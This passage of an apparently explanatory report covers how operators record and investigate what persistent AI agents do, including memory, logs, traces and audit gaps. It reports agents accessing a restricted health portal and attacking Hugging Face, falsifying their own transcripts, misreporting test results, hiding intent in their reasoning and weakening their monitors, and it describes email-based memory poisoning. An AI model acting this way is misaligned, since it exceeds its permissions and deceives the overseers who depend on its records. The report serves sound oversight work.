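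In a separate test, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a memory file for her and added to it after every exchange, without telling the owner. He could see storage use rising only because he was monitoring the server during the test. She then emailed attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after the tenth the mail server stopped working properly. The attachments took up far more disk space than the text files could have. The files matter more for visibility because someone other than the owner had given the agents a standing task, and he saw the first sign of it on a storage graph.

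### Outside content in memory

In their WhisperBench study, reported in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw with the model GPT-5.4 on emails they had written to deceive it. In 87.5% of the 56 test cases, the agent stored false information from an email, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it. The figure measures vulnerability to an attack, not how often the agent would form false memories from ordinary email. An honest email can lead to a similar error, as with the customer's 60-day terms.

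Outside content can also influence an agent without further edits to its memory. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash's memory file linked to a shared document of rules that someone other than the owner could edit. When the rules changed, Ash followed the new ones about half the time at first, and once removed members from the Discord server. An owner who reviewed the memory file would have found the same link before and after the change. If an agent's notes refer to outside documents, its operator needs to check those documents too.

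### How long discovery took

The longest well-documented delay of 2026 involves an internal OpenAI agent that was researching Australian medical spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the agent's entry into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, to 18 June, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. The agent opened public and non-public files, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the Australian government says OpenAI learned of the access in August.

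Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September at 2:42 am. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's security team found it during a daily sweep almost 36 hours later.

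OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

| Case | Who found out | Delay after the act | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox, February | The operator | Apparently minutes | The agent's commands appeared in her chat |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | About a week, according to unnamed sources | After others had contained the attack |
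| Passwords, reported in November | NordLayer | About three weeks from the first exposure, according to the vendor | Its monitoring product, and the assistant's admission |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | Up to eight weeks | A review of old runs |
| Medicare portal, June | Services Australia | Twelve weeks | An email from OpenAI |

These cases were discovered late, but they don't necessarily involve hidden memory. The published timeline of the Medicare incident doesn't mention any stored note or lost instruction, and the agent's task was an ordinary research question. OpenAI evidently had records of what happened, since its review found the incident in them, but they were among billions of others and nobody identified the relevant run for weeks. The notice to Services Australia also went unread, though for less time, because it arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

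The twelve weeks also included 29 days between OpenAI documenting the incident and writing to the agency. Disclosure was similarly delayed in another case from 2026. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki site only after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Better monitoring of agents would not shorten the delay between discovering an incident and disclosing it. Both kinds of delay have the same effect on people outside the company that runs the agent, who cannot respond to an incident until somebody tells them about it.

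### How far these cases represent ordinary use

These incidents don't show how often agents fail. Yue's job made her story newsworthy, NordLayer has a product to sell, and *Agents of Chaos* describes researchers who were invited to cause trouble. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. An office that uses an agent for its own mail and calendar faces different risks.

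Published cases also tend to be failures that people can easily see. People are likely to notice when an agent empties a mailbox, but they may never notice a note that suppresses one payment reminder. The published cases therefore probably make the typical failure look more dramatic than it is. They could easily understate the number of less visible failures, and no incident database can correct for that. Databases also lag behind events. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox on 18 June, almost four months after she posted about it.

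*Agents of Chaos* is also weaker evidence about background runs than its setting suggests. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals on their own, even when told to work autonomously. Many scheduled jobs failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February. Some attacks also failed because the agents refused requests, such as to forge an email sender or edit stored email records directly.

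Goldman describes a consultant, Bret Greenstein, whose agent arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm it and then told him it was finished. Greenstein would let an agent scan messages overnight but was unsure about letting it answer customer feedback. In the same article, Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, such a system completes all 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. The 95% figure is hypothetical, and real agents do catch some of their own mistakes, but the calculation shows why a few successful errands are weak evidence of how an agent will perform over a month of unattended work.

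The 44 coding sessions probably come closest to everyday use, because real users gave the instructions and nobody was trying to make the agent fail. They suggest that most instructions survive compaction and that prohibitions are the main concern. But the sample is small, covers one kind of work, and includes only sessions long enough to need compaction, so a firm that wants a figure for its own agent will have to measure it.

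### Signs an operator can look for

A reversed decision is often the clearest sign that an agent is acting on state its operator did not see. The agent does something the operator had ruled out, or stops doing something she asked for, as when Yue's agent went from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. The reason may be innocent. For example, a colleague with the authority to change the instruction may have done so. If nobody changed it, the technician can check whether the harness compacted the session shortly before the reversal, and whether the standing instructions or memory files changed around the same time.

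Duplicated work can mean that the agent has lost track of what it already did. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that were told to check their email and respond when appropriate. They kept replying to messages they had already answered because the instruction never said when a message counted as dealt with. The researchers revised it for several days before settling on replies to unread messages only. Under that rule, the agent will skip any message that a person opens first. In the office, the manager can search the sent mail for two similar messages to one customer and the invoicing service for two bills with the same amount, though customers may well notice the duplicates before she does.

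An unexplained preference is harder to spot because it can look like good service. The office agent may treat one customer more leniently than the others, or keep quoting a price list that nobody mentioned. A single odd reply means little because language models vary in their answers. If the habit returns in new sessions, a stored entry is a likely cause, and the operator should look for it and ask who approved it. The entry's source is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, even if that explanation is convincing.

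Finally, some reports match no change. The agent reports that it deleted a message that is still in the mailbox, or that it learned a lesson that appears in none of its files. The operator can check a few reports each week against the systems where the agent was supposed to act. She should also trace changes back to reports, because a run that sends no report gives her nothing to check. Of the office agent's 36 changes on a typical day, the manager could find 30 in the sent mail, the calendar and the invoicing service, if she has access to all three. The other six are edits to memory, and she would have to ask the technician to open those files.

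## Recording what the agent does

The technician can open the office agent's memory file and read the day's six edits as they now stand. The file alone won't show him what they replaced, which email led to them, or whether a scheduled run made them. For that, he needs a record made while the agent works, either a plain log or a trace, which links the events of one run so a reader can follow them from the first input to the last change.

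### A complete entry

Take the 22:30 run that stored a customer's announcement of 60-day payment terms, and suppose the agent also moved the email from the inbox to the customer's folder. With invented details, a complete entry for that run could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 46 of the day, in the main session, with no parent run |
| Started by | Half-hourly timer at 22:30:00, no message from a person |
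| Acting under | The agent's own mail account, token 3 (the identifier, not the secret) |
| Model | GPT-5.4 requested, GPT-5.4 returned |
| Harness | OpenClaw, November 2026 release, settings version 9 |
| Input | 200 KB, stored whole: instructions version 7, checklist version 12, memory version 41, a session summary from 19:04 and the messages since |
| Tool calls | 15, each with time, arguments and result. Call 6 read message 8841, which arrived at 22:10 |
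| Memory read | Long-term memory, version 41, at the start of the run |
| Memory write | Call 9, version 41 to 42. Old text: "Terms: 30 days". New text: "Terms: 60 days". Source: message 8841 |
| Approvals | None. Settings version 9 allow both changes without asking |
| Delegated agents | None |
| Change outside | Call 11 moved message 8841 to the customer's folder. Call 12 found it there |
| Final answer | The all-clear, which the harness dropped. No notification |

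A month later, when no reminder goes out, the technician can look up which version of the memory file the model received that day and trace the 60-day line back to version 42 and the email. Without version numbers, he would have to guess which of the agent's many edits were in the text the model received.

The entry includes the assembled input because compaction may have replaced part of the conversation with a summary before the run began. It also includes the harness version because an update alone can change what the agent does, as when OpenClaw turned dreaming on by default.

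A log should record a tool's reply separately from the state of the outside system. Ash's mail reset, for example, succeeded on the local machine but left the email on the provider's server. That is why call 12 in the table checks the folder after call 11 returns success.

An approval entry should hold the exact call that the office manager approved, with its arguments. "Approved by the office manager, 10:14" is weak evidence if the agent could have changed the draft invoice at 10:15. If the office agent had passed the email to a second agent, the second agent's entry would need to record run 46 as its parent. Otherwise the memory edit would appear in a run that nobody could connect to the customer.

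### Four places to record

The easiest way to record what the agent does is to have it write in its daily notes what it did and why, in words that the office manager understands. But it may leave things out or get them wrong, as Mira did about its new policy.

The harness is better placed to record what the agent does, since it assembles the input and carries out the tool calls. For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can stream every tool call to a company's monitoring system, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The stream shows how long each call took, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved or rejected the action or existing permissions allowed it. Sequence numbers restart when an idle session resumes, so Anthropic recommends sorting events by timestamp first.

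A harness can record a command without recording everything the command then does. For example, a harness log could have captured the commands that launched Ash's two endless scripts, but it would not have captured what the scripts did afterward.

A gateway is a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through to reach mail, calendar or invoicing. It can record each request and reply, and the agent can't switch it off by editing its own files. It doesn't record anything that takes another route, such as an edit to the agent's memory if that memory is a local file. Web access can also bypass it. Anthropic explains that Cowork's web-fetch tool runs on Anthropic's servers and that a customer's network restrictions don't apply to it, so a gateway in the office would have no record of the pages the agent read with that tool.

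The remaining place to record an agent's actions is where they take effect, in the operating system or in the service that the agent changes. An operating system can record which programs start, which files change and which computers the programs contact, regardless of what the agent reports. But these records don't include the reason for an action. For example, a line showing that a process wrote to MEMORY.md at 22:30:34 contains nothing about payment terms or the customer.

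*AgentSight* (2025) tries to link an agent's stated intent to what it does on the machine. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and requires no changes to the agent. It records the traffic between the agent and its model, which contains the stated intent, along with kernel events such as a program starting. A correlation engine then matches each exchange with the model to the system events that resulted from it. On Ash's server, such a system would probably have connected the two endless scripts to the model's answer that launched them. These links are inferred, though, and inferring them probably gets harder when several agents share a machine.

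*AgentSight* also requires access to the kernel, which a firm has on its own server but not on a provider's. Similarly, a company using Cowork can run its own security sensor inside the virtual machine of a local session, but not in a cloud session. Anthropic offers this feature only in beta.

The mail server or invoicing service usually holds the best evidence that a change happened, but it may attribute the change to the wrong person. When Cowork works through the browser built into its desktop app, its traffic looks like the user's own to the website. If the office agent used the manager's login, the invoicing service would list her as the sender of every invoice the agent sent. A separate account for the agent costs little and avoids this.

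The next table compares these places on four events, for an agent whose memory is a local file and whose harness keeps old versions of it.

| Event | Agent's notes | Harness | Gateway | Operating system | Target service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives an old note | Rarely | Yes | No | At most, that a program read the file | No |
| The agent edits the note | If the model mentions it | Old and new text | No | The file, the time and the process | No |
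| The agent moves an email | If the model mentions it | Request and reply | Request and reply | A connection to the mail server | The move itself |
| A script keeps running after the run | If the model mentions it | The command that started it | Only if the script uses it | Yes | Only requests the script sends there |

For the office agent, a harness log combined with the records of the mail, calendar and invoicing services would cover all 36 daily changes. Recording in the operating system becomes worthwhile if the agent can run commands. A gateway is useful mainly to a firm that has agents from different vendors and wants one record of their requests.

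### What OpenTelemetry covers

Records from several places are easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines such names, which it calls semantic conventions, and a format for sending records to monitoring software. The basic unit in OpenTelemetry is the span, the record of one timed operation. The spans of a run make up its trace.

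OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release.

Memory operations are a recent addition to OpenTelemetry's conventions. In April, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed operations for calling a model, invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving documents, but none for memory. Two vendor sources, Wang and Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a monitoring product, both include memory operations in the current conventions. *Memory* lists seven. Five create, update, "upsert" (create or update as needed), delete and search individual records, and the other two create and delete a whole store.

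The conventions cover memory, but they don't provide everything in the sample entry. Latitude's list of fields has no version number, so Latitude saves the full text at each write and orders the versions by the time each operation ended. That should be reliable for a single agent. If two agents wrote to the same record within moments of each other, the order of the end times might differ from the order in which the store applied the edits.

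Missing or mismatched fields can also distort the record. If a developer leaves out the text, Latitude shows that a change happened and displays "Content not captured". If the agent deletes one note and the developer has left out the note's identifier, Latitude treats the operation as deleting the whole store. Field names have also changed. Code that nagkumar91 proposed in February 2026 for the memory product Mem0 put the search text in gen_ai.memory.query, while Latitude reads it from gen_ai.memory.query.text. Software that reads one field may ignore the other.

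File-based memory causes a different problem. When OpenClaw's agent edits MEMORY.md, a harness that follows the conventions would probably record a tool call that wrote a file, so a search for memory operations would find nothing. The technician would have to add a rule that labels any write to the memory files as a memory edit.

The firm also needs to define its own fields for some other parts of the sample entry. The April conventions had fields for the requested model, the returned model, the agent's version and the conversation. None of the required or recommended fields for an agent run identified what started the run or who approved the agent's actions.

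### Gaps in product logs

In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes opened a file and returned information from it without the access appearing in the audit log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. A user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

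Copilot did leave an audit entry, but the entry didn't identify the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) locates the gap in the contents of the audit event, and heise online describes an empty entry. An investigator who searched for a salary list by name to see who had read it would still have missed the access, and a test of the log that only counted entries would not have caught the problem. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025 and adds that Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers, who would then have had no reason to distrust their older entries.

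Other gaps are deliberate or come from configuration. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's main audit log keeps metadata about Copilot use but leaves out prompts and answers for privacy reasons. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that if a company's subscription to one feed lapses, Copilot activity silently disappears from the company's monitoring.

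An operator can catch many silent gaps by counting something predictable. The office agent runs 48 times a day, so if the log has only 31 runs for Tuesday, either the agent or the recording stopped for part of the day.

In March 2026, Anthropic warned that Cowork activity did not appear in its audit logs, its data exports or its Compliance API, through which companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. It told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026) dates the API's functions for sessions on users' own machines to 11 August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* presents the extension as closing a gap. By November, Anthropic's help page for Team and Enterprise customers stated that the API captures Cowork sessions on desktop, web and mobile.

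Cowork's actions may still be missing from the file called the audit log. As of September, Anthropic listed that file's events as sign-ins, invitations and changes to chats, files and projects, with no tool calls or memory edits. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes the export as "significantly narrower" than the API. A buyer who asks whether Cowork has audit logs therefore needs to ask which record the vendor means. The transcripts are available only on the Enterprise plan. The OpenTelemetry stream is also available on the Team plan, but Anthropic cautions that it doesn't replace audit logging for compliance.

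According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcripts omit the system prompt and the model's reasoning. By default they also cut each tool input or result at 10,000 bytes, though a reviewer can request up to about a megabyte. Anthropic reconstructs transcripts of sessions on users' machines from the requests that reach its servers, so these show what the user asked and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device". A project's standing instructions appear as ordinary user messages, so it is hard to tell a rule in a file from a request that the employee typed.

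When the harness compacts the history, the transcript shows a marker where the old content was replaced, followed by the new content. But if the company has set a limited retention period, the transcript omits the new content up to and including the assistant's last message. Someone investigating a case like Summer Yue's might then see that compaction took place but be unable to read the summary that left out her instruction.

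Scheduled runs in the cloud are the hardest to follow. Each run is a separate session, and no field gives the task's name or schedule. The session belongs to an agent, not an employee, so a search by employee misses it. For these runs, the OpenTelemetry stream carries only metadata, even if the company has turned on content capture. A small firm on the Team plan would learn from the stream when its overnight tasks ran and whether their tool calls succeeded, but not what the agent wrote.

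The company's own archive can miss sessions even when the original record is complete, because new sessions take a few minutes to appear in the Compliance API. A program that requests only sessions active since its last request can permanently miss one that was still being processed, so Anthropic recommends overlapping the time ranges of consecutive requests by a few minutes.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

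The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) contains the text of both provisions, though its new dates come from a proposal that legislators later changed.

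None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the date for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

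FireTail (2026), a security vendor, claims that Article 12 applies to most enterprises that use AI, which seems too broad. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and checking a person's creditworthiness, and an agent that handles mail, appointments and invoices to business customers probably isn't among them. It could fall under the Act if the firm had it sort job applications. A firm that built its own agent for that purpose might also have the provider's duties.

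The Act also leaves most of the logs' contents open. It specifies individual fields, including the period of use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention agent memory, so a company might well comply with Article 12 and still be unable to tell which version of a note its agent had read. Anthropic's downloadable audit log goes back 180 days, slightly less than six months, so a company that relied on it to meet the retention rule would have to download it more than twice a year.

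### Privacy, secrets and cost

Storage is a poor reason to record less. Suppose each of the office agent's 720 daily calls takes 4 KB with its result, and the input at the start of each of the 48 runs takes 200 KB. The calls take 2.9 MB a day and the inputs 9.6 MB, for a total of about 12.5 MB a day, or 4.6 GB a year. Even if the recorder saved the whole input again each time the harness called the model, up to 16 times in a run with 15 tool calls, the total would be only about 57 GB a year.

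The stronger objection is that a full record is a second copy of the firm's mailbox. It keeps emails that the office manager has deleted, and it lets the technician read what customers and colleagues wrote to her. Most of these people never chose to use an agent. OpenTelemetry makes capturing messages optional, partly for this reason. An early version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any software that could record prompts to have a way to turn that recording off, and listed data privacy as the first reason.

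Secrets can also end up in the record. A full log of the ten sessions in the NordLayer case would have contained ten more copies of the production passwords, perhaps on a server that more people could access. Anthropic notes that nothing masks credentials or personal data in its transcripts. Turning off content capture in the OpenTelemetry stream reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an error message can repeat part of the request that caused the error.

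Keeping only metadata would avoid most of this, but it would reduce the 60-day note to something like "memory write, 22:30, succeeded". The office manager couldn't tell that line apart from the entries for the day's five other memory edits, which may all be harmless.

A reasonable compromise is to record changes more fully than reads. The firm could keep the full text of the 36 daily changes, which is about 144 KB, along with any message that led to a memory edit. For other reads, it could keep the message number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that shows whether a later copy is identical. The hash can't restore a deleted original. The firm could delete the full inputs after 90 days, which leaves time for a wrong payment term to cause a missed reminder and for somebody to investigate.

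Automatic masking needs exceptions. A filter that removes all bank account numbers from the log would protect customers' data, but if a fraudulent email led the agent to replace a supplier's account number, the log would not show the change. Keeping the last four digits would usually reveal it without exposing the whole number.

A single retention period for all records works badly for persistent agents. Anthropic applies retention to each model call separately, so a session that outlasts the retention period loses its earliest calls first, and those may contain the user's instructions. If the firm deletes all logs after six months, the agent could also keep using the 60-day note for years after the only record of its source is gone. The firm could instead keep the record of each memory write for as long as the agent keeps the entry, and delete both together once the time for investigating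 mistakes has passed.

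## Reconstructing what happened and checking the agent's own account

An investigation often starts with a complaint. Suppose that on Tuesday 10 November a client phones the office manager to ask why the firm turned down a meeting on Thursday at 15:00. The manager is free that afternoon and never saw the invitation. The office agent declined it during a background run, and the technician has to find out why from the firm's records.

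### Working back from the effect

He starts with the calendar service, because its history shows that the refusal was sent and from which account. From there he works back one step at a time until he reaches something a person wrote.

| Step back | Where he looks | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| The outside change | Calendar history | The agent's account declined the invitation at 11:31 on 10 November |
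| The tool call | Harness log, searched by invitation number | Run 24, call 7 |
| The input at that step | Stored input of run 24, plus the results of calls 1 to 6 | Standing instructions, checklist, memory version 338, the client's email, Thursday's calendar |
| The memory in that input | Memory version 338 | "No client meetings on Thursday afternoons" |
| The run that wrote it | Log of memory writes | The dreaming process added the line at 03:00 on 20 October |
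| The original source | Daily note for 19 October, then the chat behind it | The manager's message: "No client meetings Thursday afternoon, I'm at the dentist" |

The manager meant one afternoon, 22 October. The daily note still mentioned the dentist, but the dreaming process dropped the reason and made the rule apply to every Thursday. Run 24 followed the rule it received, so the error occurred three weeks earlier, in the dreaming process, which nobody had complained about. If the technician deleted only the line in the memory file, the dreaming process might make the same rule again from the daily note. He also has reason to check how the process interpreted the other remarks from that week.

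The input is usually the hardest part to recover. He needs the text as it stood just before call 7, so if the log holds only the input from the start of the run, he has to add the results of the first six calls in order. He also has to find the run that wrote the memory. If the dreaming process reworded the line in early November, a search for the exact sentence leads to the rewording, and he has to compare successive versions to get back to October.

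Some complaints are about something that didn't happen, so there is no outside change to start from. When a payment reminder fails to go out, for example, there is no tool call, and the technician has to start from when the agent should have acted. He picks the first run after the invoice fell due and checks what that run received.

### Testing whether the memory caused the refusal

The stored input shows that the model had the line about Thursdays, but not that it declined the meeting because of that line. The line had been in the memory file for three weeks, or about 1,000 runs, and nearly all of those runs had nothing to do with meetings. Run 24's input also included other text that might explain the refusal. For example, Thursday's calendar might have shown an internal meeting at 14:30, or the client might have written that the following week would suit her just as well.

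The technician can test the link by rerunning the step with and without the line. He restores the input as it stood before call 7 and disconnects the real tools so that the test can't send anything to the client. He then has the model choose its next action 20 times each way, because single tries might differ by chance. If the model declines 18 times with the line and twice without it, the line very probably made the difference. If it declines 18 times with the line and 17 times without it, he should look at the calendar or the email instead.

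A second copy of the memory can hide its effect. If the input also contained the daily note, the model could still decline after he removed the line from long-term memory, and he might wrongly conclude that the memory wasn't the cause. He should remove all the copies first and then put them back one at a time. He could also try a corrected line, such as "No client meetings on the afternoon of 22 October", to test the repair as well as the diagnosis.

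Restarting at call 7 tests only the last choice. The line might have affected an earlier choice, for example by leading the agent to skip checking the manager's free hours. Restarting from the beginning would catch this, but the model may then make calls it didn't make the first time, and the technician would have to invent the replies. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. So before removing the line, he should check that the full original input still produces the refusal. If it never does, he won't learn much from removing the line.

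An input of 200 KB is about 50,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, so 40 repetitions use about two million tokens. A firm can afford that when a client is angry, but it can hardly afford it for each of the agent's 36 daily changes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and access training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An operator who rents a model can at best run it.

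### Automatic searches for the faulty step

Reading a long trace is slow, so a firm might want a language model to find the faulty step, but early results were poor. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

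*TRAIL* (2025) used 148 long traces in which people had marked 841 errors. Models had to identify both the type and location of each error, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on earlier results by having the model propose a correction to a suspected step and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This found the decisive step in 47% of the Who&When cases from automatically built systems, compared with 17% for the baseline, and in 29% of those from hand-built systems, compared with 12%. The method resembles the technician's re-run, except that the model only predicts the result.

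The models behind these scores are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The tasks also differ from the refused meeting, whose cause lay in another run three weeks earlier. A program that searched only the trace of run 24 could at most find the line in the input. The volume of traces is also still a problem. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes large collections of real traces as redundant and mixed, which can lead software that learns from them to focus on unimportant failures. For now, a firm can reasonably use a model to suggest which steps to examine, as long as somebody then checks them against the records or with a re-run.

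### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented attempt at a large reconstruction covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws and had meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated over an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

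The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Reading eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, and no time for the transcripts. They therefore used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of these agents had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers don't believe it deceived them, but they have no way to confirm this.

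Wijk and colleagues read the records carefully but still misunderstood some of them. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The program they used to sort messages by topic mixed up attempts to fool the automated scorer with attempts to tamper with logs, so their charts combine the two. They also had to reconstruct timestamps, which may be slightly wrong. Many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why.

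Some of the activity was missing from the data. The researchers had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They still depended on OpenAI for what they saw, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They write that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

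In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they had a reason to make the transcripts look better. An office agent has no such scorer, but the finding shows that a trace can be wrong even when the harness appears to have recorded every call.

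OpenAI lost some of the evidence before anyone knew it mattered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, in an internal service for installing software. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity later that month, but the people who handled an outage of the service in July didn't know its significance. They erased the board when they rebuilt the service, and agents soon created another. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI connected it to the attack the next day, 69 days after the first note.

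The office technician can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If he corrects the line about Thursdays before copying the memory file and the logs, he may lose the version he needs for the re-run. He should make the copies first, unless the agent is still doing damage.

### How much weight each record deserves

Asking the agent why it declined the meeting would be much quicker and can give the technician a useful lead, but the technician should check the answer against records that the agent didn't write. The answer will probably be sensible, but the model producing it has no record of how an earlier call made its choice beyond the text still in its context. If compaction has removed that text, the model can only guess.

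| Evidence, strongest first | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the changed system | Whether the change happened | It may name the wrong account, and it rarely gives a reason |
| Logs kept independently of the harness | Which computer or file a program touched | They often leave out the content |
| Harness trace | Which call made the change and what the model had received | It may be incomplete, or within the agent's reach |
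| Visible reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | It may omit something that influenced the model |
| The agent's summary | What the agent told the operator | It may be false, or true and incomplete |

This order is for finding out what changed. The records at the top are much less useful for finding out why. For example, a group of outsiders recovered about 18,000 posts, including most of the deleted ones, from the edit history of a little-used German wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had been active. But collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* acknowledges that the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about their motives. In the Hugging Face case, investigators who had the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, whereas early coverage had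 reported that they were stealing the benchmark's solutions.

Independent logs are most valuable when nobody suspects anything yet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute discovered an agent had gone outside the limits of a test because the institute's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. That monitoring didn't depend on the agent mentioning what it had done. The institute then found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs.

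The agent's summary belongs at the bottom because it can misrepresent work that the other records describe correctly. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing one, then told the user that it had converted the tests. Anyone who read the reasoning or compared the files would have caught this. The 2% comes from coding and shouldn't be applied directly to an office. If it did hold there, an agent with 48 runs a day would misreport about one of them.

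### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

Reasoning is faithful if it contains what led the model to its answer. If the agent's reasoning about the refused meeting included "she doesn't take client meetings on Thursday afternoons", the technician would know to check the memory file. If it mentioned only a busy calendar, he still couldn't rule out the memory as the cause.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested a similar situation by putting hints into test questions and selecting the cases in which a model had evidently changed its answer because of the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. A retrieved memory can work much like a hint, so a model might well use the Thursday line without mentioning it. The study used early 2025 models and exam-style questions, so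 the percentages may not apply to current agents.

Reasoning can still be very informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated plainly in their reasoning that they intended to cheat, and that a second model could flag this. But when OpenAI penalised such statements in training, much of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. Reasoning is therefore better evidence if the provider hasn't trained the model to make it look good, but an operator usually can't tell whether the provider has done so.

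The newest models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how useful its reasoning is for monitoring, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The newsletter Transformer adds that Astra can control its reasoning text. Still, OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings may be correct, but if the monitor relied partly on the reasoning, some of the drop in flags could be because the reasoning reveals less.

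Many operators can't read the reasoning anyway. *TraceLab* (2026) examined the session logs that Claude Code and Codex save by default and found the reasoning text encrypted in both. If the technician has only the tool calls, their results and the agent's messages, the re-run is his best way to find out why the agent declined.

### An agent that denied removing its monitor

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary internal coding work had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes both.

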